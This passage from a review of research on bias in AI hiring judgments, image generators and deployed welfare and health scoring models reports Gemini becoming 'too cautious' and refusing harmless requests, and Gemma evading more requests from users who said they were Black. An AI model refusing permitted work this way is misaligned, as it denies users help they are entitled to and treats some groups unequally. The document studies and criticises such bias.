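Names had the opposite effect on hireability. All 19 models rated people with Black-associated names as more hireable than people with white-associated names, by 3 points on average.

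The gap in professional tone is the largest but the hardest to interpret. The African American English texts contained features such as "gon'" and "-in'" for "-ing", which look informal in many varieties of English. The experiment included no equally informal text in another dialect, so it cannot separate a penalty for dialect from a penalty for informality. The hireability gap is more worrying, though it rests on only 15 pairs of texts. This gap matters most for systems that read interview transcripts or messages, because people who speak the dialect may write their CVs in standard English.

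The gap between dialects can grow when a model compares texts directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the tweets in the 2,019 matched pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, either one at a time or in pairs. They measured the gap as the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. For DeepSeek-V3, the gap was about 52% larger on average when the model saw both tweets together. It also grew for most traits in GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, but not consistently in other versions of Llama.

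By contrast, models in the hiring experiments with names gave tied ranks to identical applications. Two texts in different dialects are never identical, so a model has a visible difference to base a ranking on.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the effects of dialect and stated identity by asking two open models to complete sentences on sensitive topics. One model, Gemma 3, refused or evaded requests 7.5 percentage points more often when users said they were Black than when they said they were white. Most of these responses were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma evaded 630 of about 2,200 requests from users who said they were Black, but 116 when the request was in African American English and stated no identity.

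The personal statement seems to have caused the evasions, and the dialect did little to prevent them, since Gemma also evaded only 95 of the requests in standard English that stated no identity. The paper concludes instead that dialect bypasses the model's safety training.

### Stated race, gender and disability in 29 models

Dialect is an indirect cue. Wang, Shen and Thaler tested the most direct one in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (May 2026) by adding a block to each résumé that stated the candidate's gender and race and whether they reported a disability. They used American labour statistics to generate candidates for 177 occupations. Each of 29 models made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications.

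The researchers then estimated how much weight each model gave to every attribute:

log (odds of choosing A over B) = identity weights × differences in identity + qualification weights × differences in qualifications + effect of order

For the 20 models with post-training, the average weights were 0.119 for women, 0.079 for Black candidates and −0.066 for disabled candidates. At these weights, in 100 choices between equally qualified people, a woman would beat a man about 53 times, a Black candidate would beat a white one about 52 times, and a disabled candidate would beat a non-disabled one about 48 times. All 20 models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, but some favoured disabled candidates while others penalised them.

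Human employers have treated disabled and Black applicants worse than the models did. In an analysis of 169 correspondence experiments, disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses and Black applicants 32% fewer, while women received 4% more. This comparison is loose because employers were deciding whether to answer an application, while the models had to choose between two people.

Ten of the comparisons paired a post-trained model with a version of it trained only to predict text. The weights below follow from the changes Wang and colleagues report.

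| | Weight before post-training | Weight after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.026 | 0.127 | 396% |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 413% |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.088 | 152% |
| Qualifications | | | 235% to 352% |

Before post-training, the models barely responded to qualifications (last row), so their choices were close to random. Post-training made them respond more strongly to almost everything on the résumé. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew somewhat faster than the weight on qualifications. The disability penalty more than doubled but grew more slowly than that weight, so it shrank relative to the benefit of a year of education or a better grade.

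The researchers also changed one candidate's label, for example from non-disabled to disabled, and measured how far each layer's internal state moved towards choosing that candidate. They then subtracted the result for the version without post-training. In Olmo-3-32B, the three labels had almost no effect in the early layers, but their effects diverged later. At the last layer, post-training had shifted the effect by +0.440 for race, +0.267 for gender and −0.083 for disability.

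This measurement tracks movement towards an answer, so it is closer to measuring what information the model uses than what it encodes. It shows where in the network the difference develops but adds little evidence about the cause, because the internal state at the last layer almost directly determines the answer.

Wang and colleagues looked for a cause in the post-training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in the study whose training data are fully public. Among 110,295 safety examples, 5.8% mentioned gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. Examples with arguments for a group's equality were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race.

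The matched models are good evidence that post-training changed the decisions, although one pair combines two different releases of Llama and two post-trained models share the same starting version. The evidence for the explanation based on training data is much weaker. It comes from comparing three groups in one family of models, and safety examples make up only about 5% of the post-training data. The researchers did not retrain a model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty disappeared.

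### What models write about disabled applicants

In an earlier résumé experiment, described by Keita and colleagues, Glazko and colleagues (2024) used a subtler cue than a stated disability. They added disability-related awards to a résumé, and GPT-4 ranked it lower than an otherwise identical one without them. An award should help an applicant or make no difference, so weaker qualifications cannot explain the lower ranking. Instructing the model to be fair reduced the bias.

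Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, examined how models discuss disabled applicants. They had six models write conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a teacher or software developer. The candidates were blind, autistic or had cerebral palsy, apart from a baseline candidate with no stated identity. Some profiles added gender, along with nationality for jobs in the United States or caste for jobs in India. The 47 profiles produced 2,820 conversations, which the team checked for eight kinds of harm:

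| Measure | What it counts | Example from a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| One-size-fits-all ableism | Treating everyone with a disability as alike | Being blind would make him more cautious |
| Infantilisation | Doubting a person's competence or independence | How would he monitor pupils? |
| Technoableism | Presenting technology as a fix for disability | With the right tools, they can be as productive as others |
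| Anticipated ableism | Giving weight to other people's possible prejudice | Parents might be unsure about a blind teacher |
| Ability saviourism | Offering help that nobody has asked for | We could give him a dedicated assistant |
| Inspiration porn | Admiring someone only for their identity | His background could inspire pupils |
| Superhumanisation | Assuming extraordinary talents | Autistic people often have intense focus |
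| Tokenism | Valuing someone mainly for diversity | Hiring him would improve our diversity |

At least one of these harms appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates and 43.3% of those about the baseline candidate. Some harms were up to 58 times as common for disabled candidates, but there were only 60 baseline conversations, so a single one can greatly change that ratio. Four commercial or widely used tools for detecting toxic language flagged nothing.

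Adding a marginalised gender or caste raised the average score on the last three measures by 10% to 51%, compared with 6% for men and Brahmins, a historically privileged caste. Disabled Dalits, whose caste has historically been confined to stigmatised work, faced more tokenism than disabled Brahmins. Every profile with a caste also had a disability, so the experiment can't show how the models would discuss Dalits who aren't disabled.

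GPT-5 assigned most of the labels, and its agreement with experts was good but varied by measure (F1 of 0.75 to 0.97 in the main check). The definitions are a bigger problem, because a conversation about screen readers can count as technoableism even though a fair employer would also need to discuss equipment. The results are strong evidence that models write about disabled people in stereotyped ways, but they do not show unequal hiring, because the measures record what the managers say and not whether the candidate gets the job.

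### Class

Evidence on class is limited. The largest name tests combine realistic applications, many occupations and a comparison with human employers, and none of the class experiments here has all three. Most of the class experiments state a person's class outright, which few applicants would do.

*SocioEval* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models 240 questions each, such as whether to hire an upper-class or a working-class person based on first impressions of their clothing. The share of biased answers ranged from 0.42% (one answer) for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 33.75% for Mistral Small. Across the models, 25.13% of answers to questions about lifestyle were biased, compared with 2.31% for education.

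Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products. Their figures don't support their conclusion that bias is greatest between distant classes. The highest rate, 18.92%, was for the upper and upper-middle classes, which are adjacent, while the rate for the upper and working classes was 10.58%. The questions give no relevant facts about either person, so they test whether a model will accept a loaded choice more than how it would assess an application.

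Education experiments point in different directions:

- In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad' (2025)*, all the models strongly preferred college applicants who were the first in their family to attend or who qualified for a fee waiver.
- In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), models recommended less reputable universities to people described as lower-class. For Mistral, the reputation score was 41% lower than for upper-class profiles.

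The same model could favour poorer applicants when acting as an admissions officer and steer them towards less prestigious universities when acting as an adviser. Such advice is not necessarily biased, because a cheaper or more accessible university may suit someone with little money. But if the model leaves out the top universities, applicants may not learn about the scholarships there.

Schooling is an especially difficult signal of class to interpret because, unlike a name, a degree is also a qualification. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) varied educational background alongside race and gender. To isolate the effect of class, researchers would need cues that don't indicate ability, such as a parent's occupation.

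Medical experiments provide better evidence because they hold the clinical facts constant. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a test in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's identity. The models recommended advanced scans significantly more often for high-income patients than for low- or middle-income patients. They directed homeless patients more often to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that income and insurance affected the answers of three Chinese models more often than education did.

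In the dialect tests, a model's penalty for African American English could involve class as well as race. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged a Black speaker to be more working-class when he used the dialect.

### Caste

Caste is a hereditary ranking that still affects work and pay in India. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tested models with questions that the text did not answer, so the correct response was that the answer could not be determined. A score of 0 means no lean towards the stereotype, and 1 means the model always chose it.

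When cultural cues implied a person's caste, open models had an average bias score of 0.60, the highest of any category. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. Scores for gender were the lowest, with several models near zero. GPT-OSS-120B still scored 0.41 when caste was stated outright. But when the text contained the answer, caste scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.14, which suggests that stereotypes matter most when a model has little other information.

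Results from hiring tests are more mixed. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four open models on résumés for 14 jobs in India, using either surnames linked with protected castes and tribes or other surnames. They found no statistically significant difference in scores or shortlisting between the two groups. Individual scores sometimes differed sharply. One model gave Pooja Nadar 55 and Pooja Duraisamy 78 for the same résumé, but other differences went the opposite way. Surnames may be a weak signal of caste to these models. The paper also cites one earlier study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often and another that found no effect.

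Pay advice depends more clearly on stated identity. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, asked nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, about salaries, raises and prices in the Indian technology industry. The questions differed only in one stated identity, such as a caste, a disability or a rural home. The average gap between two answers was 20.2%, calculated as

gap = |a − b| ÷ average of a and b × 100

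This formula can make small differences look large. If a model suggests a 10% raise for one person and 8% for another, the gap is 22%. The formula also ignores direction, so random variation adds to the average instead of cancelling out. Nair and colleagues therefore checked whether models ranked the groups in the same order each time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the highest average for questions in English was 0.274. That is more consistent than chance but far from a fixed ranking, and different models favoured different groups. For most models, the largest gaps were between urban and rural users, and gaps by disability were typically close behind. A model might treat a rural home as information about local pay, but that kind of explanation fits a disability gap less well.

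Instructing a model to ignore caste does not reliably remove caste effects. In *Sima AIunty* (2026), models rated possible marriage partners from the viewpoint of someone from a traditional family of a given caste. Ratings still differed by caste when the prompt included an instruction to ignore it. For Llama, the instruction reduced the preference for partners of the same caste, but ratings still depended on how close the two castes were.

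### Has post-training fixed only what it targeted?

Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that is easiest to spot. An auditor will notice if "Lakisha" scores lower than "Emily", but may not recognise a penalty for dialect. The best evidence is that the same 19 models, asked the same question about hiring, favoured Black-associated names but penalised African American English. However, dialect also changes the text that the model is judging, so the difference may not come from post-training.

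How plainly an identity is stated cannot explain the results on disability, because Wang and colleagues stated gender, race and disability equally plainly and only disabled candidates were disadvantaged on average. This result and the high scores for caste in *ImplicitBBQ* fit the idea that post-training addressed some identities less than others. The null result for caste surnames and the preference for poorer college applicants fit this idea less well.

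Most developers do not publish their post-training data, so researchers usually have to infer what a company targeted from how its model behaves, which makes the argument partly circular. Researchers could test it directly by post-training several copies of one model, varying only how much of the data concerned disability or dialect, and repeating the hiring experiment on each copy.

Kondapally and colleagues came closest, by training Llama 3.1 8B to give both tweets in a pair the score it had given the standard English one. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for about half of the traits but widened for several others, including intelligence. Results were also mixed when it rated the tweets side by side. Dialect bias may persist because post-training neglects it, but these results suggest that targeting the bias directly will not be enough to remove it.

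## Measuring how generated images and text portray people

An image generator asked for a picture of a person has to give that person an apparent race and gender, whereas a model that assesses a job application can leave both out of its answer. Researchers therefore test image generators mainly for representational harm, by counting how often each group appears and examining how it is portrayed.

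Many image generators are diffusion models. A text encoder converts the prompt into an embedding. Guided by this embedding, the generator starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. The prompt "a doctor" does not specify a skin colour, so the generator supplies one from patterns in its training pictures and captions. Different starting noise produces a different doctor, so a single picture is weak evidence of a generator's tendencies. Some newer systems build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence, but they also fill in whatever the prompt leaves out.

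### Where the missing details come from

Training captions often leave out what their writers consider normal. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared pictures from Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, with its training data. Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures with "engineer" in the caption, but in only 10% of the generated ones. The researchers measured amplification in percentage points as

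|women in generated pictures − 50| − |women in training pictures − 50|

Bias amplification is how much further the generated images are from an even gender split than the training images are. For engineers, it is 40 − 25 = 15 points. But training captions mentioned gender for 68% of female mechanics and only 30% of male ones, and captions for engineers followed a similar pattern. Among training images of engineers whose captions did not mention gender, 10% showed women, so the amplification falls to 40 − 40 = 0. The generator, prompted with "engineer" alone, had matched the gender ratio of these images. Across 62 occupations, average amplification fell from 12.57 points to 4.35 when the comparison used only captions that resembled the prompts and did not mention gender. The generated images were still just as skewed, but the training data explained more of the skew.

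Filtering training data can also change the balance of men and women in generated images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that removing sexual and violent pictures sometimes led a model to generate more men and fewer women.

The text encoder adds associations of its own. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) examined CLIP, an encoder that several generators use, and found that the embedding of "firefighter" was more similar to that of "male firefighter" (0.971) than to that of "female firefighter" (0.919). For "nurse", the female version was closer (0.973 against 0.951).

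Video generators can reuse the text encoder's embedding of a prompt at every step. *FAIRT2V* (2026) generated 100 videos for each of 16 occupations and found that the gender balance closely followed the encoder's associations between occupations and gender. It concludes that the encoder is the main source of the bias. The match alone does not prove this, because the encoder and the video generator could have learned the same associations from similar data.

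In many recent systems, a language model first interprets or expands the prompt, following hidden instructions called a system prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) tested eight image generators on 1,024 prompts. The four that used a language model produced more skewed pictures than the four that did not, although the two sets also differed in other ways. Removing the system prompt while keeping the same model weakened the gender associations in the text embeddings, which is better evidence that the system prompt contributes to bias. Specifying one attribute could also bring in others. For example, "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair.

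### Counting faces and choosing a reference

In the standard test, researchers generate many pictures from a prompt such as "a photo of the face of a nurse". People or software then label each face by perceived gender and skin tone, and the researchers compare each group's share of the pictures with a reference.

The choice of reference can reverse the verdict. Suppose women make up 88% of nurses in a country, and two generators each draw 100 nurses:

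| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Women drawn | 85 | 55 |
| Difference from the workforce (88%) | −3 points | −33 points |
| Difference from equal shares (50%) | +35 points | +5 points |

Chance could easily explain the differences of 3 and 5 points, but not those of 33 and 35. Generator A therefore passes the comparison with the workforce but fails the one with equal shares, while generator B does the reverse. The workforce comparison tests whether a generator exaggerates an existing imbalance, and the equal-shares comparison tests whether it shows women and men equally often.

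Pooling results across occupations can hide both problems. A generator that draws every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man draws 50% women across equal numbers of nurses and engineers.

The best-known early study, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022), compared generated images with the American workforce. It used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures for each of ten occupations. A classifier labelled 99% of the pictured software developers as white, compared with 56% of software developers in American labour statistics. The researchers chose some occupations for their known imbalances, so the results do not describe a typical job.

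*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) used an equal gender split as its benchmark. It generated 50 pictures for each of 30 professions and found that none of the four models reliably came close to a one-to-one ratio. By this standard, a generator that accurately depicted the mostly female nursing workforce would count as biased.

### Newer generators

In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company published results for two of its generators. These figures are for prompts that describe one person, such as "a doctor":

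| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |

GPT-4o was more varied, but 54% of the prompts still produced people of only one gender in 20 tries. OpenAI's reports on its 2026 generators, the *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, include no such figures, so they do not show whether the improvement continued.

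Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in January 2026. Each model drew 400 pictures for each of four nearly synonymous prompts. The table shows the share of men:

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
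| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

An auditor who tested only the prompt "someone" would conclude that both models favour women. Software classified 96.4% of the faces as white. But the skin in Gemini's pictures of "a person" averaged about 5 on the ten-point Monk skin tone scale, so the software may have labelled some ambiguous faces as white. Make-up and warm lighting could also have darkened the measured tone.

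The 96.9% white share for GPT Image 1.5 is far above the 67% OpenAI reported for GPT-4o. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the models and prompts differed and Balestri used the API rather than the ChatGPT app.

Image generators also affect how attractive people look. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) studied 51,300 faces that 27 generators made from prompts that didn't mention looks. Twenty-three of the generators had enough rated pictures to compare, and human raters found the faces from all 23 more attractive than photographs of real people.

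Three automated measures all gave the lowest scores to faces generated from prompts for Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian people. Because the software might score white faces higher in general, the researchers also applied it to photographs. On one measure, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in photographs and 0.61 in generated pictures, so that tendency cannot explain the whole gap in the generated pictures. The ranking still depends on software whose scores match human ratings only moderately well.

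Alvero and colleagues then asked 570 Americans to assess job candidates. Participants who had seen especially attractive generated faces rated the same real candidates as less hireable and advanced fewer of them to interview. Retouched photographs had no such effect. This is some of the most direct evidence that generated portraits can affect decisions about real people, although it comes from a simulated hiring task.

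Researchers can test written portrayals in the same way, by requesting many texts and counting what they contain. When Park and colleagues converted the embeddings of neutral occupation prompts back into words, the text often included gendered terms absent from the prompts. The decoded text and the finished picture agreed on demographic attributes only 64% of the time. In longer texts, researchers can also examine how characters talk about one another, as Phutane and colleagues did with invented conversations between hiring managers.

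### Disabled people as wheelchair users

*Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) found a wheelchair in nearly 100% of the pictures generated from the prompt "a person with a disability". *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) examined 119,680 pictures from 17 models and found the same tendency in every model. Prompts for "disabled" or "mobility impaired" people mostly produced wheelchair users, and pictures of blind people often included blindfolds.

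A picture can show a disability only through something visible, which partly explains why image generators so often depict disabled people in wheelchairs. But these images are a poor guide to who is disabled. Lichtenberg and colleagues cite figures showing that cognitive disabilities are slightly more common among American adults than mobility disabilities (13.8% against 12.2%). They left cognitive disabilities out of their own test because these are harder to see.

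The team also divided each group's frequency in pictures of disabled people by its frequency in pictures with no stated disability. For the prompt "disabled", the ratio was 11.4 for older white women and 0.31 for young white women. Disability becomes more common with age, so some of this difference is realistic, but the study cannot show how much because it did not compare the ratios with population figures.

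CLIPScore, a common quality measure, can give higher scores to stereotyped pictures of disabled people. It measures how closely a picture's embedding matches the embedding of a text. Pictures with wheelchairs matched descriptions of disabled people best but were the least varied. A developer who chose a model by this score alone could end up with one that shows wheelchairs more often and produces less varied pictures.

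Lichtenberg and colleagues relied on software and had no disabled annotators. Software can count wheelchairs, but it is poor at detecting whether a picture is demeaning. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) summarises a study in which people with various disabilities assessed generated pictures. The study found negative stereotypes of disabled people as sad or lonely wheelchair users. It also found that the assistive device was sometimes more visible than the person, and that the people shown varied little in gender, age and race.

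### Signs of poverty and wealth

An image generator can show class through clothes, buildings, roads and possessions. Bianchi and colleagues found that "an Ethiopian man and his car" produced a picture of poverty, while the same prompt with "American" did not. Adding "wealthy" to such prompts did not reliably remove the signs of poverty. Conversely, the prompt "a poor person" produced faces with dark skin. *A Friendly Face* (2023) found that three image generators all associated poverty with dark-skinned men.

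*GeoDiv* (2026) scored pictures of places and objects for affluence. Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31, while those of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Britain averaged 3.53. Dirt or gravel roads appeared behind 77% of the cars in pictures of Nigeria, while paved roads appeared behind 85% of the cars in pictures of the United States.

Countries differ in wealth, so images that show some as poorer on average are not necessarily distorted. The lack of variety among images of the same country is more clearly a problem. Nigeria has paved roads and rich people, and a generator that rarely shows them portrays almost everyone there as living at the national average.

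### Adding diversity, and the Gemini episode

In July 2022, OpenAI began to adjust DALL·E 2's pictures when a prompt such as "firefighter" did not specify race or gender. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the aim was to reflect the world's population. After the change, users were 12 times as likely as before to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

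OpenAI's announcement did not explain the method. The AI Incident Database records that Richard Zhang, a researcher at Adobe, asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and received an image of a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". This suggests that the system had added the word to the end of the prompt.

Google's attempt to make generated images more diverse failed publicly in February 2024, about three weeks after its Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people. MobileSyrup reported that users who asked for Nazi-era German soldiers or America's Founding Fathers received racially diverse groups. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*). Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

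Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan did not specify whether the tuning involved hidden words in prompts, further training or both.

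OpenAI later tested for this kind of mistake with prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which it expected no variation. GPT-4o's pictures had the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. A generator that always drew white men would also do well on that prompt, so the test is useful only when combined with a measure of variety for open prompts.

### Mirror, correct or ask?

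Some argue that generators should mirror the world, which gives developers a measurable target and avoids obvious falsehoods. But developers must still choose which part of the world to mirror, since the world's population and the American workforce have very different racial mixes. Mirroring also reproduces the results of past discrimination. Bianchi and colleagues cite psychological research finding that repeated exposure to stereotypical pictures strengthens social categories, and that the resulting stereotypes predict discrimination.

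Others hold that generators should correct imbalances by showing groups more equally. This suits a children's book about careers better than an illustration for a report on who works in nursing. Park and colleagues propose a compromise in which a language model writes new instructions for each prompt and varies only the attributes the user left open. Their method reduced the skew and followed prompts almost as accurately as before. However, their benchmark consists of occupations, so it does not test the historical scenes that Gemini got wrong.

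A generator could also ask what the user wants, which would help when the purpose is unclear. But questions about every unspecified detail would be tedious, and when a program requests thousands of images, there may be nobody to answer. Generating images of several different people for one prompt would often make the question unnecessary. OpenAI already lets users state attributes or set preferences, and says its figures do not imply that there is a single correct balance.

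Asking the user how people should be portrayed seems best when a wrong guess would matter. When the prompt is open, it seems best to vary the people portrayed, but the historical or local setting should limit that variety. No single reference population can serve all these purposes, so an audit is easier to interpret if it compares its results with more than one.

### Does coding faces repeat the problem?

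Counting perceived race and gender seems to repeat what critics of face databases object to. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues point out that invented people have no inherent gender or ethnicity, so there is no true label for them. They propose comparing whole collections of pictures instead.

*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) generated pictures from neutral, feminine and masculine versions of the same captions, then measured how similar the pictures were. Those from neutral prompts were consistently more similar to those from masculine prompts than to those from feminine ones. This method doesn't require anyone to assign a gender to individual faces, although the prompts still divide people into two genders. It also cannot measure, for example, what share of the engineers in the pictures a viewer would see as women.

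Labelling people by how they are perceived is easier to defend when the people are generated than when they are real, because an invented person has no identity to misrepresent and a stereotype affects viewers through what they perceive. This defence is strongest when a varied group of people assigns the labels and can answer "unclear", and weaker when the labels come from software limited to two genders. Seshadri and colleagues, for example, used CLIP to classify the generated faces. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP's text encoder to encode prompts, so the classifier and the generator could share the same associations.

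## Records of deployed systems in health care, welfare and advertising

Records from an organisation that uses an AI system can show whom the system scored, where the organisation set the threshold, whether staff followed the scores, and sometimes what happened to people afterwards. These records are harder to interpret than tests with invented applicants, where researchers choose the inputs, because nobody assigned people at random and the organisation decided what to record.

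One problem is missing outcomes. A welfare office finds out whether a claim contains an error only if someone checks the claim, so the office cannot count the errors its model missed among unchecked claims. The way the office chooses claims to check can also distort what a model learns.

Suppose 20% of women and 20% of men on benefits have an error in their file. Investigators check 100 men at random and find 20 errors. They also check 100 women after tip-offs, which are right half the time, and find 50. A model trained on these files will estimate that women are two and a half times as likely to have an error. If the office uses the model to choose whom to check next, it will find more errors among women because it checks more of them, and those cases become training data. The office can avoid this feedback loop by checking some people at random and measuring each group's error rate only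 on them.

### Predicting the cost of care instead of illness

American health systems use risk scores to find patients who need extra help, such as more contact with nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such commercial algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Missing outcomes were less of a problem here because the hospital had records of illness and spending for patients the algorithm had not selected.

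The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at one academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile. The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score.

At the threshold for automatic consideration, Black patients were sicker than white patients, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8. They also had more signs of poorly controlled illness, such as high blood pressure.

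The algorithm predicted future spending, and Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If one patient will cost $9,000 and another, equally ill, will cost $7,200, a model that predicts both costs perfectly will still select only the first at a threshold of $8,000. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. An audit that checked only the accuracy of its cost predictions would have missed the label bias.

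Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on access to the programme with a simulation. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict.

They also trained new models on the same data to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The 26.7% figure is a better guide to what changing the target could achieve in practice.

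According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health. The new target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, though Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports 84%.

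The study measured the gap in illness directly, but its explanation for Black patients' lower costs, mainly unequal access to care, is an inference. It did not measure how many patients became sicker because they missed the programme, and its detailed results come from a single hospital.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In welfare systems, a high score brings an investigation instead of help. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. Many had to repay years of benefits in full, sometimes over small paperwork mistakes.

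Dutch officials used a machine-learning model, among other methods, to select parents for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, writes in its *Methodology* that the Dutch data protection authority and the media criticised the model for using claimants' income and whether they were Dutch nationals. These features made poorer families and foreign nationals more likely to be selected.

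The use of nationality is well documented, but the records do not show how many families would have escaped the scandal if the tax authority had never built the model, because officials also selected parents in other ways and strict repayment rules left those investigated with heavy debts. The government apologised and resigned in January 2021.

### Rotterdam's fraud model

The evidence about how Rotterdam's model worked is much better. From 2017 to 2021, the city used it to rank about 30,000 people on welfare, and investigated around 1,000 of those with the highest scores each year. Investigators required some to supply documents and searched the homes of others. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, its code and its training data, which the city had disclosed by accident.

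The model combined 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people by up to nine questions about their characteristics. It had 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, mental health history and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. About 20 of these inputs concerned language.

The journalists first compared groups in the real training data. They then copied the data, changed one characteristic, such as gender, for everyone, and scored the copies with the model. The second test shows how much the model used that characteristic, although it can create unlikely people, such as a pensioner with a toddler.

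- People with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch when only the language inputs changed.
- Women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men.
- Parents were over-represented among those flagged by a factor of almost 1.7. Changing only whether people had a child gave a factor of 1.09, so most of the difference came from other characteristics that parents tended to share.
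- People with financial problems were more than twice as likely to be flagged as those without, in the comparison of real records.

The effects of individual characteristics added up. When the journalists gave everyone in the data the profile of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than 26% of them, over five times the rate for the profile of a single Dutch man.

Younger people also received higher scores, and age was by far the model's most important input. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880. Around half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% of those the city checked at random. Many of the people not chosen at random were selected through tip-offs or campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. This makes selection bias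 likely, but the journalists could not establish which groups it affected.

They also lacked the fraud labels, so they could not calculate error rates by group. The results show that the model gave higher risk scores to people with poor Dutch language skills or financial hardship, but not whether it was wrong about them more often. The model was not very accurate overall, and the city's own evaluation found it only 50% better than random selection. If random checks find 21 cases in 100, checks on people flagged by the model would find about 32 in 100, so roughly two-thirds of those flagged would have broken no rule.

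Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the inputs four times before it suspended the model in 2021. It agreed that language was an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but noted that some Dutch-born residents also have poor literacy. The city defended early checks, saying they prevent overpayments from growing into large debts. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, external auditors had also criticised the city because people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

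### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam set out to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, assessed new welfare applications instead of people already on benefits, and used only 15 inputs. According to the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, the model marked applications as worth investigating or not, and an employee then reviewed the result.

Tests on past applications revealed bias, so Amsterdam revised the model. The Digital Speaker's blog post *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* says that the developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. From April to July 2023, the city ran the revised model on real applications.

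The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and that the city abandoned the system. According to the blog post, the model first treated migrants and men unfairly, and later Dutch nationals and women. MIT Technology Review (2025), which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, reports that the city found the system neither fair nor effective.

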